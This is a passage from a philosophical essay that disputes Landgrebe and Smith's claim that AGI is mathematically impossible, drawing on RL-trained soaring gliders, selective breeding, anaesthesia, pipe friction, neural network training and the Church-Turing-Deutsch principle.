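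Reddy and colleagues call their approach "model-free" because it bypasses the physics of the atmosphere, but they did use some models. They used equations for the glider's own motion to separate the effects of the wind from those of its turns. They also used the records to estimate, for each situation and action, how likely each situation was to come next, which makes a table of 45 × 3 × 45 = 6,075 probabilities. The table describes roughly what the glider will sense next, but nobody could use it to reproduce the movement of the air over California.

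Landgrebe and Smith therefore face the same choice as with the chaotic ribbon. Either the table counts as an adequate and synoptic model and (1) is false, or the glider coped without such a model and (2′) is false. The glider is the better example because it flew in open air on different days and did not have to wait for the system to return to a known point.

### Vultures, moths and a simulated glider

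In *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network in simulation to follow a thermal that drifted with the wind. The network received six quantities, including its climb rate and the wind speed, and a memory of the previous eight seconds. The researchers then compared its flights directly with 243 climbs by wild vultures, totalling 9.4 hours. The network and the vultures both circled at an average radius of about 30 metres, with similar speeds, climb rates and bank angles.

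Part of this agreement was built in, because Flato and colleagues chose the strength of the simulated thermal to fit the vultures' average climb rate and radius. The network and the vultures also learn in a similar way, which is more interesting. Adult vultures climb faster than young ones, and only the adults' climb rate depends on their angle to the wind. As the network trained, its internal activity also became more closely tied to the angle to the wind.

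The network needed between 9 and 15 million seconds of simulated flight, or roughly 100 to 170 days. It did poorly in thermals weaker than those it had trained on. When the researchers added gusts about as strong as the average wind, it did no better than a glider flying straight with no thermal.

Insects that follow a scent face a similar problem. Turbulence breaks the scent of a female moth into thin strands, so a male cannot find her just by flying toward stronger scent. He meets a whiff, then clean air, then perhaps another whiff. Insects typically fly upwind when they catch the scent and sweep from side to side across the wind when they lose it. Neither reaction requires the insect to solve the equations of the flow.

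The evidence about which cues birds use is indirect. Reddy and colleagues argue that birds could sense vertical acceleration and the twist on their wings, and they propose experiments to test whether birds use these cues. They also allow that a bird may keep a running estimate of where nearby thermals are, which would be a modest model. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that birds cope with partial models than to the claim that they have none.

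### Learning when the odds change

A defender could object that the laws governing air don't change, while Landgrebe and Smith are mainly concerned with systems whose rules do. Simon grants that the more a system's distribution changes over time, the harder it can be to find a good approximation. A reward whose odds change without warning is a simple version of this problem.

The glider's learning rule has a simpler form for such cases, with no later rewards to consider:

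new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

Suppose a crow thinks there is a 50% chance of finding food in a certain bin. It finds food on two visits and nothing on the third. Counting food as 1 and nothing as 0, a learning rate of 0.2 gives

0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60,
0.60 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.68,
0.68 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.68) = 0.544.

With a learning rate of 0.6, the estimates would be 0.80, 0.92 and 0.368, so one empty bin would take the faster learner from near certainty to pessimism.

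Which rate is better depends on how stable the bin is. If the true chance p stays the same, the estimate ends up fluctuating around it with a standard deviation of

√[η p(1 − p) / (2 − η)],

where η is again the learning rate. For p = 0.75 this is about 0.14 at the slower rate and 0.28 at the faster one. But suppose the chance suddenly drops from 0.8 to 0.2, perhaps because the council has fitted a lid. After five more visits, a slow learner who had the old chance right will still overestimate the new one by about 0.20 on average, and a fast learner by less than 0.01. A good learner should therefore learn slowly when the odds are stable and faster when they keep changing.

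A program can adapt to changed odds by raising its learning rate after a run of large errors, and it needs no information about why the odds changed. The field glider adapted more crudely. Reddy and colleagues explain that its thresholds for a high or low reading rose with the day's turbulence, so on a rough day it ignored fluctuations that it would have acted on in calmer air.

However, the designers of such machines must decide beforehand which quantities the machine will track. A real crow may one day find the bin gone and a picnic nearby, and no learning rate for the bin accounts for that change.

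### Whether the skills are too narrow to count

Landgrebe and Smith's comments on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, suggest how they would answer. They call it a stunning achievement, but say its method works only for a narrow set of problems, in confined settings with fixed rules and few dimensions. The open sky is not such a setting, but people reduced it to a table of 45 situations, which is. They picked the cues and the levels, and they chose acceleration as the field glider's reward after finding that it learned nothing when they rewarded vertical wind speed. The finished glider followed fixed rules and did not learn during a flight. It could climb in a thermal, but it had no strategy for travelling from one thermal to the next, let alone for finding food or avoiding a hawk.

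All of this supports their claim about crows, since the glider falls far short of one. But (2′) is about any machine that copes with a complex system, so a machine with a single skill is enough to refute it. Landgrebe and Smith could narrow it again, to machines that cope with everything a crow or a person copes with. They would then need to explain why a machine with one skill can cope with unpredictable surroundings but a machine with many cannot. One possible reason is that each skill exploits some regularity, such as the link between a lifted wingtip and a nearby thermal, and engineers cannot find all the regularities of an open world beforehand. That is a serious argument, but it no longer relies on the claim that turbulence and other complex systems are impossible to model.

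Another complaint is that the machines trained in simulators, which are themselves models. This is true of the 2016 glider, Flato and colleagues' network, and recent work such as *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a simulated glider learns to use thermals approximated by a few simple mathematical functions. Flato and colleagues also penalised their network according to its distance from the centre of the thermal, which a trainer outdoors could hardly measure. The 2018 glider is the exception, because it learned its strategy entirely from flights in real air, although the choice of cues came from a simulation.

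In any case, the complaint gives little support to the impossibility premise. The simulated cube of air could not predict any real thermal and was far calmer than the atmosphere, but it still revealed cues that worked outdoors. If such a crude simulator can prepare a machine for real turbulence, useful models of complex systems are easier to get than the premise suggests.

In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that models can never fully capture natural systems such as the climate and the brain. The glider did not need a model that fully captured the air. In the 15 situations where lift is about the same at both wingtips, its strategy resembles an existing set of simple rules of thumb for soaring.

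Machines still fly worse than birds in rough air. *A wind-tunnel gust generator for soaring birds and small UAVs*, a 2025 paper, observes that birds appear to handle gusts easily, while operators of small drones mostly fly them in open places and fairly calm weather. It attributes the drones' difficulty to control systems that are too weak and too slow to counter gusts. This is an engineering problem, which the paper aims to help solve by studying how birds handle gusts.

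The parrot is a harder case for critics than the soaring bird. Landgrebe and Smith reserve the word "intelligence" for responding adequately to a situation without preparation. The glider had 15 days of preparation, so by this definition its soaring is not intelligent. Young vultures also need practice, so their soaring would not be fully intelligent either. A parrot that solves a new problem on the first attempt does something none of these machines did. To show that no machine could do it, Landgrebe and Smith need an argument about novelty rather than unpredictability, because both birds and machines can deal with unpredictable air.

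## Third test case: applied sciences that work with partial models

People bred livestock, anaesthetised patients and laid water mains long before anyone could describe the genes, brains or turbulence involved. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning would rule out such success. If complexity makes things impossible to model mathematically, he says, it seems to follow that there can be no scientific understanding of anything in the physical world, let alone of human behaviour. Yet scientists understand many things well enough and keep improving that understanding, sometimes by inventing new methods. He adds that people can build steam engines and computers even if they cannot fully analyse them.

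Steam engines and computers are poor examples for Rapaport's purpose, because Landgrebe and Smith count them as logic systems. The steam engine is better evidence against the separate claim that engineers need a mathematical model before they can build something. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of what such engines can achieve until 1824. To test the impossibility premise itself, Rapaport needs applied sciences that deal with complex systems, such as breeding, anaesthesia and the design of pipes and aircraft.

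### Selective breeding

A farmer who wants heavier sheep breeds from the heaviest ones. Their lambs usually grow up heavier than the old average but lighter than their parents, because some of the parents owed their size to good pasture and not to their genes. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the rule that breeders use, the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

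The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average. Heritability is the share of the variation between animals that comes from gene effects which parents pass on and which simply add up:

h² = V_A / V_P,

where V_A is the variance due to those effects and V_P is the total variance. Suppose the flock averages 60 kilograms, the chosen parents average 66, and the heritability is 0.5, which is typical for adult size. The lambs should then reach an average of 60 + 0.5 × 6 = 63 kilograms. With a heritability of 0.1, they would gain only 0.6 kilograms.

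The equation leaves out which genes matter, what they do and how they interact. To predict several generations ahead, breeders often assume that infinitely many genes each have an infinitely small effect. Hill calls this biologically unrealistic, but it fits much of the data well.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith explain that predictive models are hard or impossible to obtain in biology because very many causal factors are almost always involved. In breeding, the large number of factors helps, because the total of many small influences tends to follow a bell curve, as the total of many dice does. A breeder can then predict the average of the next generation without knowing any of the individual influences.

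Predictions for individual animals are less reliable. A bull gives no milk, so breeders have to predict how much his daughters will give. In American dairy bulls, predictions from the records of a bull's ancestors had an accuracy of 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Breeders had expected 0.35 from the statistical model. Adding genetic markers from across the genome raised the accuracy to between 0.56 and 0.58, against an expected 0.69. Hill calls the improvement spectacular, although even 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation between bulls (0.58² ≈ 0.34). He also reports that when he and his colleagues applied the same methods to mice, the predictions fitted changes in body fat very well in one experiment and changes in appetite rather poorly in another.

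The best-known long-term experiment began in Illinois in 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance. Researchers started with a single population of maize and bred separate lines for high protein, low protein, high oil and low oil. According to *The Effects of Selection* (1915), 17 years of selection had raised protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in the high line and lowered it to 7.71% in the low line. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports 32% protein in the high line and 4% in the low line after 100 generations. Oil had gone from 4–6% to 20% in the high line and 1% in the low line.

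A straight line through the first 17 years would have put the high-protein line at 34% after 100 years, close to the real figure. The same method would have put the low-protein line at about minus 8%. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt in the low-protein line to a physiological limit. The low-oil line ended up with too little oil to measure. Both low lines still had genetic variation, because protein and oil quickly rose again when researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

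The breeders had produced the high-oil and low-oil lines without knowing which genes were responsible. Researchers later crossed the two lines to look for those genes. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference, none of them more than 2%.

Selection also changes the population, so breeders face a problem that Landgrebe and Smith raise about machine learning: new cases stop resembling the training data. In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model on 899 maize lines from three traditional European varieties and used it to choose parents for faster early growth in three rounds of selection. The plants improved by about two standard deviations, but only part of the predicted gain appeared in the field, and the model's accuracy fell sharply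 from round to round. Two parallel runs of the experiment also gave different results. Retraining the model on data from earlier rounds made it more accurate again. The model was useful even though it went out of date much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

The breeder's equation is therefore adequate for its purpose, but it is hardly synoptic, since nobody could build a sheep from it.

### General anaesthesia

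Anaesthetists work on the human brain, the system that premise B3 is about. In October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave a patient ether before a surgeon cut a tumour from the patient's neck, and within months surgeons in Europe were using ether too. None of them had a model of what it did to the brain. The London doctor John Snow judged the depth of anaesthesia by signs such as breathing and eye movements, and he designed an inhaler to control the strength of the vapour. Early anaesthesia was much more dangerous than it is now. In January 1848 fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail.

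Anaesthetists can predict doses well. For inhaled anaesthetics, they use the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic, this concentration is about 2% in a middle-aged adult, and it falls by roughly 6% with each further decade. Patients differ so little that 1.3 times this concentration keeps about 95% of them still.

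Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Halothane, for example, dissolves in oil about 160 times as readily as nitrous oxide (laughing gas), and patients need only about a 140th of the concentration. The rule has exceptions, since some substances dissolve readily in oil but don't anaesthetise anyone.

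Researchers now know many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on. Propofol strengthens a signal by which nerve cells inhibit one another, while ketamine mainly blocks a signal by which they excite one another. Researchers have not agreed on how such different actions all lead to unconsciousness. Anaesthetists also cannot predict what a particular nerve cell will do, or rule out the rare case of a patient waking during surgery. They therefore monitor the patient and adjust the dose throughout.

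Landgrebe and Smith cite intoxication as evidence that intelligence needs the whole brain. Anaesthesia is a controlled form of intoxication, and doctors produce it reliably with models that leave out nearly everything about the brain. But switching a system off, as when someone unplugs a computer, is much easier than building one. Anaesthesia is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that no useful prediction about the brain is possible, but it is no evidence that engineers could make something that thinks.

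### Pipes and aircraft

Hydraulic engineers deal with turbulence every day. To choose a pump for a water main, an engineer has to know how much pressure the water will lose to friction:

Δp = f × (L / D) × (ρv² / 2).

Here L is the length of the pipe, D its diameter, ρ the density of water and v its average speed. If the water flows smoothly, in layers, the friction factor f follows exactly from the equations of motion. For turbulent flow there is no such exact formula, so engineers rely on measurements. In 1913 Heinrich Blasius summarised the results for pipes with smooth walls as

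f = 0.316 / Re^(1/4),

where the Reynolds number Re is the speed times the diameter, divided by the water's kinematic viscosity.

Suppose water moves at one metre per second through 100 metres of smooth pipe, 10 centimetres wide. Then Re is about 100,000, f is about 0.0178, and the pressure loss is

0.0178 × (100 / 0.1) × (1,000 × 1² / 2) ≈ 8,900 pascals,

roughly the pressure under 90 centimetres of water. The exact formula for layered flow would have given 320 pascals, and the pump would have been far too weak. For ordinary rough pipes, engineers expect such calculations to be right to within 10 or 15 per cent, and they choose a slightly stronger pump to be safe. They have no idea where any particular eddy will be, and they don't need to know.

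Aircraft designers also began with measurements. In 1901, after disappointing flights with their gliders, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small model wings. They made their first powered flight two years later. Designers now compute much of the airflow, but their programs usually approximate the turbulence using constants from experiments. Designers also still need wind tunnels and test flights.

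Rapaport quotes a correspondent, William Jacobs, who illustrates the general point with a glass of water. No model of the water's moving molecules is perfect, so an engineer asks how much accuracy the job requires and designs for that. Landgrebe and Smith define an adequate model in the same way.

Rapaport also asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in similar patterns. They exaggerate the point about blood, which flows smoothly in the brain's smaller vessels. Even where the flow is turbulent, its average may be enough to calculate how much oxygen reaches the nerve cells. The electrical patterns are a more serious difficulty, because nobody knows which of their details thinking depends on.

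### What Landgrebe and Smith accept

Landgrebe and Smith would not dispute much of this. In a 2023 paper, they wrote that the models of physics are all strictly speaking wrong, but that engineers still use them to make reliable cars, planes and MRI scanners. They were following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who holds that the fundamental laws of physics describe idealised models, not nature itself. (Rapaport also cites Cartwright, but for her advice to combine many partial theories with practical knowledge.) In 2024 they added that such simplified models took great effort to develop and exist for only a tiny sample of complex systems. In 2026 they granted that mathematics can model complex systems "partially, approximately, and for limited purposes".

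A footnote in the book lists exceptions to the rule that biologists lack predictive models. Landgrebe and Smith mention certain features of single-gene diseases and of infectious diseases, and the way antibiotics act. Infectious disease is a large exception. If each person with measles would infect 15 others in a population without immunity, an outbreak should shrink once more than

1 − 1/15 ≈ 93%

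of people are immune. This is a useful prediction about a human society, which is certainly a complex system. It leaves out who will fall ill and when, and it becomes unreliable if people without immunity mostly mix with one another.

The exceptions also weaken the comparison with the halting problem, Landgrebe and Smith's main example of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport points out that we can tell whether some programs will halt, although no method works for all programs. Similarly, a proof that no method can model every complex system would not show that the brain cannot be modeled.

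In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith extended "complex" to all of inanimate nature, so the planets now count as complex. Machines remained exempt because Landgrebe and Smith had defined nature in 2023 as the material things that people did not make.

They can still say, as they did in 2024, that the solar system is close enough to a logic system for us to treat it as one. This is consistent, but it weakens their argument. If the solar system is complex and astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead, then complexity alone does not prevent useful models. A model's usefulness depends on how good an approximation the task requires and whether anyone can obtain it. Premise B3, that the brain is complex, does not establish either of these for the brain.

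### Brakes without a model

In the 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that engineers can build an artefact to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They relaxed this a few pages later. In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings had read the book as defining a machine as something whose outputs engineers know and intend, and whose behaviour in any situation is predicted by some mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith objected that their book contains no such definition, and said that engineers must have some way of testing a machine, but not necessarily a mathematical one. They gave the example of braking, saying that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows the tyres of a car or an aeroplane.

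These statements conflict. Stopping within a certain distance is a requirement, and manufacturers build cars that meet it. Engineers do have equations for the grip of a tyre, such as Hans Pacejka's "Magic Formula", a curve that they fit to test measurements. If a fitted curve counts as a mathematical model, then tyres have one, but so do turbulent pipes. Otherwise, engineers can build to requirements without a mathematical model.

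Landgrebe himself has compared the design of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried different data and architectures until something worked. He also considers the result one of the highest achievements of human culture.

Defenders could reply that tests are enough for tyres because conditions vary in only a few ways, such as speed, load and how wet the road is, whereas nobody could test a machine on every conversation it might have. This is a good reason to be cautious about a machine that has passed its tests, but it does not show that the machine will fail. Driving examiners license people after less than an hour of testing, even though they can't test them on every road.

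### Which wording survives

Landgrebe and Smith have worded the impossibility premise in several ways, and applied science refutes only some of them.

| Wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No predictive model fits the data from complex systems | False. The breeder's equation and the formula for pipes are predictive models that fit. |
| Predictions about complex systems are never reliable enough for technology | False. Pumps and anaesthetic doses depend on them. |
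| No model of a complex system is both adequate and synoptic | False if predicting one quantity counts as emulating the system. Otherwise it stands. |
| Nobody can model the total behaviour of a complex system | Stands. None of these sciences attempts it. |
| No obtainable model of the brain is good enough for human-level performance | Neither refuted nor supported. |

Rapaport's quotations show that the book contains the false wordings, but the 2026 paper mostly relies on the claim about total behaviour. That claim is plausible but doesn't rule out AGI, because Landgrebe and Smith allow that machines can partially emulate the human mind, and partial emulation might be enough.

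The success of applied sciences gives critics little reason to expect that a partial model of the brain would be enough. Breeders, anaesthetists and hydraulic engineers succeed largely because they need only a few quantities, such as an average weight, a dose or a loss of pressure, that don't depend on most of the details. Rapaport borrows a similar example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which information about each atom of gas would only distract a balloonist. The balloonist needs only the temperature and pressure to fly. But nobody has found a comparably short list of quantities for holding a conversation.

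## The defence that only machines need models

If only machines need adequate and synoptic models, as (2′) states, Landgrebe and Smith can accept that people comfort each other and vultures soar without such models. Two claims in their 2026 paper together amount to this defence. The first is that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no computer can reproduce behaviour that nobody can model. The second is that brains can respond suitably to processes that mathematics cannot capture, an ability Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence.

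If both claims are true, people and vultures are no longer counterexamples. But the claim about computers leaves open what the models must represent and who must have them.

### What a trained network is a model of

The engineer, the running machine, or the organism that the machine is supposed to match might need a model. That model might describe the world, a brain, or only a procedure for learning. For example, engineers train the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and do not write out their behaviour by hand.

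Training starts with a huge collection of text and a network of simple calculating units, whose connections have random strengths. The network estimates which word comes next, and a training program compares the estimate with the real text. It then changes each strength θ slightly in the direction that reduces the average error L:

θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ,

where η sets the size of the change. After a vast number of these steps, the engineers freeze the strengths and the network is ready for use. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them.

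The engineers have a complete mathematical description of this learning procedure, but no model of the people who wrote the text or of anybody's brain. They don't know the final strengths until the training program finds them. Landgrebe and Smith call the result "implicit" mathematics, because the equations come from feeding data into a machine rather than from a mathematician's thinking. They regard the finished network as an approximate model of its sample text.

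In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith considered the objection that engineers often build things by trial and error, without a mathematical model. They replied that if a device does what its makers intended, a mathematical model of how it works exists, or somebody can build one. They thought this was even clearer for neural networks, since every trained network is an algorithm.

This is probably true, but it weakens the requirement. If trial and error one day produced a machine that coped with people, its own program would be the mathematical model, and the engineers would not have needed one beforehand. Any machine that worked would therefore meet the requirement, so we can't use the requirement to rule out such a machine in advance. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten remarks that people build things they don't understand all the time. The reviewer also considers a reading of the book in which its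 arguments from complexity show that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI, not that nobody can build one.

The defence also changes what the model is about. A trained network's algorithm specifies exactly what the network will do, so we can call it a model of the network. That doesn't make it a model of Ben when the network talks to him, or of Anna's brain when the network takes her place. The models that Landgrebe and Smith consider unobtainable are models of people and brains. Every program has a mathematical description, but that doesn't show that a program needs a model of a person or a brain.

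Brains may have such a description too. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that the processes in complex systems are "of course lawful", but that people can't work out the laws. If so, brains and networks both follow rules, but we know only the network's. That difference in our knowledge doesn't settle which of the two can cope with Ben.

| Who might need a model | A model of the world | A model of a brain | A model of a learning procedure |
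|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Yes, according to the 2021 argument about self-driving cars | Yes, if premise A2 is true | Yes, and engineers have one |
| The running machine | Yes, according to (2′), but nobody has shown this | Only if it works by emulating a brain | Only while it is learning |
| The organism | No, according to Landgrebe and Smith | No | No |

### The argument on page 116

Landgrebe and Smith's book contains a short argument that would explain why programs differ from brains, if it worked. Simon quotes it from page 116 in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* It has four steps:

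1. A computer can run only computable functions, which are all combinations of a small stock of basic functions.
2. A model that consists of these functions is "always a model of a logic system", even when people use it to approximate a complex system.
3. When a computer runs the model, the model becomes a process in the computer, which is itself a logic system.
4. The computer is "not a subsystem of the complex system it approximates".

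Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can adequately and synoptically model a complex system. The argument does not apply to brains, because they are complex systems, not logic systems.

Simon replies that this confuses what a model is with what it is about. An architect's cardboard house is a concrete model, and it has to share the shape of the real house. A mathematical model, such as an equation for a falling stone, does not have to resemble its subject in this way. A running program is a concrete model of a process in a computer, in the trivial sense that everything is a perfect concrete model of itself, but it can also be a mathematical model of a thunderstorm.

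Eclipse prediction shows that step 4 is irrelevant. An astronomer's computer is not a subsystem of the solar system in the relevant sense, since its workings don't affect how the planets move, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can predict the planets' movements almost exactly. If a computer can model a system without being part of it, step 4 gives no reason to think that a computer cannot model a brain.

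Simon also says that the page 116 argument "proves too much", because a program can itself be complex. One of his examples is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Three live squares in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever, but a five-square pattern called the R-pentomino keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. No method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether another given pattern will ever appear, so people often have to run the game to see what happens.

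Landgrebe and Smith could respond by tightening the definition, so that an adequate model must predict a system's behaviour without fully simulating it. Simon anticipates this response. Complex systems might then have no adequate models, but neither would some programs that run on an ordinary laptop. Being impossible to model would therefore no longer distinguish brains from machines.

In his 2023 review, Simon argues that neural networks also have several of the seven properties while they are learning. Their parameters evolve. Training often gets stuck in an arrangement that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall, so a single run can differ from the average over many runs, which makes the process non-ergodic. Two runs that start almost identically may also end up far apart. Some of his comparisons are loose. For example, a network's parameters change during training, but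 it doesn't usually gain new kinds of part, as an evolving system does. But Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has even one of the seven properties.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that the Game of Life does not model a complex system and only produces output that resembles some aspects of one. They compared it to Penrose tiling, in which a few fixed shapes cover a surface in a pattern that never repeats. They added that ChatGPT's output resembles that of human intelligence, but that this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

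They are right that resemblance doesn't make a program complex. But Simon's main point was that a program can model a complex system without being complex itself. They respond by repeating that nobody can model a complex system mathematically, which is what the page 116 argument was supposed to prove. Their definition of AGI also covers any AI that copes about as well as people do, whatever kind of system it is. Rapaport asks whether an AGI has to be a complex system itself to act in a complex world, and the resemblance argument gives no reason to think it does.

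Their better reason for treating machines differently is that a machine's phase space is fixed. A phase space is the set of all states a system can be in, given the quantities that describe it. An organism's phase space, they say, changes. In their example from 2021, a child learns to walk, swim or play tag, and so acquires new ways her behaviour can vary.

This contrast depends on Landgrebe and Smith describing the child by her skills and the machine by its parts. A computer with one gigabyte of memory always has the same eight billion bits, but those bits can store a chess game today and a Swahili dictionary tomorrow, and the number of their possible states has more than two billion digits. If we describe the computer by what it can do, it gains new dimensions whenever someone installs a program or it learns a task. If we describe the child as a collection of particles, the same kinds of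 quantity describe her before and after she learns to swim. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that children can go on learning new kinds of skill and machines cannot, but they can't establish this by pointing out that a computer has a fixed number of bits.

### Whether organisms have a special power

Rapaport asks why an AI could not manage conversation when people do, and whether we have "some mysterious, vitalistic ability" that machines cannot have. Vitalism is the old doctrine that living things contain a force absent from other matter. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they reject any such force. They call their position "nomological monism".

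This is consistent with (2′), but it only rules out a possible difference between people and machines, without identifying the actual one. If Anna's brain is matter that obeys physical law, some physical feature of it must enable her to do what no computer could. Landgrebe and Smith still have to name that feature and explain why a machine could neither have it nor do the same things without it.

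The book does contain an argument about living things, which Rapaport quotes from page 197. The argument is that a machine is inanimate and has no living cells, so it cannot produce the molecules it would need to survive or reproduce. If it could, engineers would be able to create life, but they can't, because organisms and all their functional parts are complex systems, which nobody can model. Rapaport replies that it isn't obvious that living or thinking things are not machines. He points out that even the philosopher John Searle, a famous critic of AI, wrote that our bodies and brains are machines. The argument also shows at most that nobody can build a living thing. An AGI only has to cope, and a further argument would be needed to show that coping requires being alive.

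A thought experiment by Schulz and Hastings suggests that the word "machine" can't support the exception either. They imagine a civilisation of inorganic beings whose engineers made simple, self-copying cells. Some of the cells froze, drifted to Earth and became the ancestors of all life here. Schulz and Hastings call the story highly improbable. But if it were true, we would be machines by their definition, which includes whatever evolves from an artefact, and Anna would still be able to comfort Ben. Landgrebe and Smith dismissed such stories in 2024 as close to science fiction and insisted that machines are planned logic systems. They can define the word that way, but then they have to show that everything engineers could ever build, or set going, would be a machine in that sense.

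Landgrebe and Smith come close to giving up the contrast between machines and organisms in another reply. Rapaport had noticed that a textbook they rely on, by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, describes complex systems as "algorithmic". They answered that the word refers to algorithms that run in nature, not in computers. But if organisms run algorithms, then running an algorithm is not in itself what makes machines unable to cope. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say what nature's algorithms can do that a computer's cannot.

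### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Some physicists and philosophers argue from materialism to the opposite conclusion, that a computer could do whatever a brain does. They rely on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finitely realizable physical system. David Deutsch observed that every computation is a physical process (Quanta Magazine, 2015). The same laws of physics govern a person using an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator, though the two work very differently. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) explained that classical physics and Turing machines do not satisfy the strong form of the principle, because classical quantities vary continuously while a Turing machine works in discrete steps.

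Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument from this principle in three steps:

1. The brain is a finitely realizable physical system.
2. It changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) gives the change in a closed system over a time t, where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone likes.

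Landgrebe and Smith first reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics does not support it because physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised settings. That is a fair reason not to treat the principle as established. But if the principle is uncertain, so is whether a computer could simulate a brain, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show that a computer could not.

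Their second reply is that a simulation needs H and the brain's starting state, and nobody has either. With this reply they concede, as mentioned earlier, that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics "uncomputable once known".

Given this concession, (2′) is false as a claim about every possible machine. If a file with the equations and the complete state of Anna's brain turned up on a hard drive, a sufficiently powerful computer could run the exact simulation discussed earlier. With a suitable body, it would cope with Ben as she does, without an adequate and synoptic model of him. The remaining limit is on engineers, who have no way of getting the file.

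Landgrebe and Smith say elsewhere in the paper that processes which nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". Taken literally, this contradicts the concession, because a process can be computable even if nobody discovers its equations. They probably mean that nobody can write a program to compute such a process.

How much this limit matters depends on how much of the file an engineer would need. Predicting one brain might require the state of every particle. But the brains of eight billion people are all in different states, and Anna stays intelligent while hers changes from second to second. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Stuart C. Shapiro, who observed that human intelligence covers a range and that an AGI only has to get within it. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* includes an analogy with the SP-1200, a drum machine popular with hip-hop producers.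 The machine could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. Simon also points out that nobody could copy a particular artificial network exactly without its parameters, although nobody thinks such networks are impossible to build.

Engineers cannot learn from any of this which features of a brain they could safely leave out. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten mentions the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all its neural connections, yet in 2023 nobody could model its behaviour. A wiring diagram does not show how strong the connections are or how each neuron responds, so the example supports the view that brains are hard to model.

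### Whether this is still mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith have not softened their main conclusion. The 2025 edition of their book still describes AGI as impossible "for mathematical reasons", and the 2026 paper begins by calling it "mathematically impossible". But near the end of that paper, they write that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models.

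These claims don't fit together well. In the book, as the Astral Codex Ten reviewer quotes it, they attribute the impossibility to "a priori reasons of mathematics" and deny that missing data or the limits of our brains cause it. But if nobody can measure the starting conditions or work out the parameters, missing data *are* a cause. In 2024 they also traced the limit to the "almost certainly biological" foundations of our mathematical skills, which makes our brains part of the cause.

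The halting problem would remain unsolvable even for someone who had the complete text of every program. But in the case of the brain, according to the 2026 concession, the obstacle is a lack of information.

Rapaport puts his complaint about the missing proof in similar terms. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (there can never be one), and finds evidence only for the first. He notes that on page 188 of their book, Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but almost immediately add that leaders in the field have ruled out the kind of revolution that AGI would require. Smith says of such a revolution, "We are not holding our breath," in the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule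 the world* (2022). The remark is a reasonable way to express a forecast, but it would be odd if they had a proof that no such revolution could happen.

A defender could answer that the practical obstacle has mathematical causes. In a chaotic system, for instance, a finite number of measurements will never support an accurate long-range forecast. This is a good mathematical reason to think nobody will ever predict what Anna will say a year from now. It doesn't follow that nobody can build something that converses as well as she does, because Anna can't predict what she will say then either.

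The 2026 version therefore supports the narrower conclusion that nobody can obtain an exact model of a particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith also believe that nobody will build by hand or train a rougher model that is good enough for human-level performance. They may be right, but this is a prediction about research, and given the concession, it is not mathematically guaranteed.

### Whether they argue for the exception or assume it

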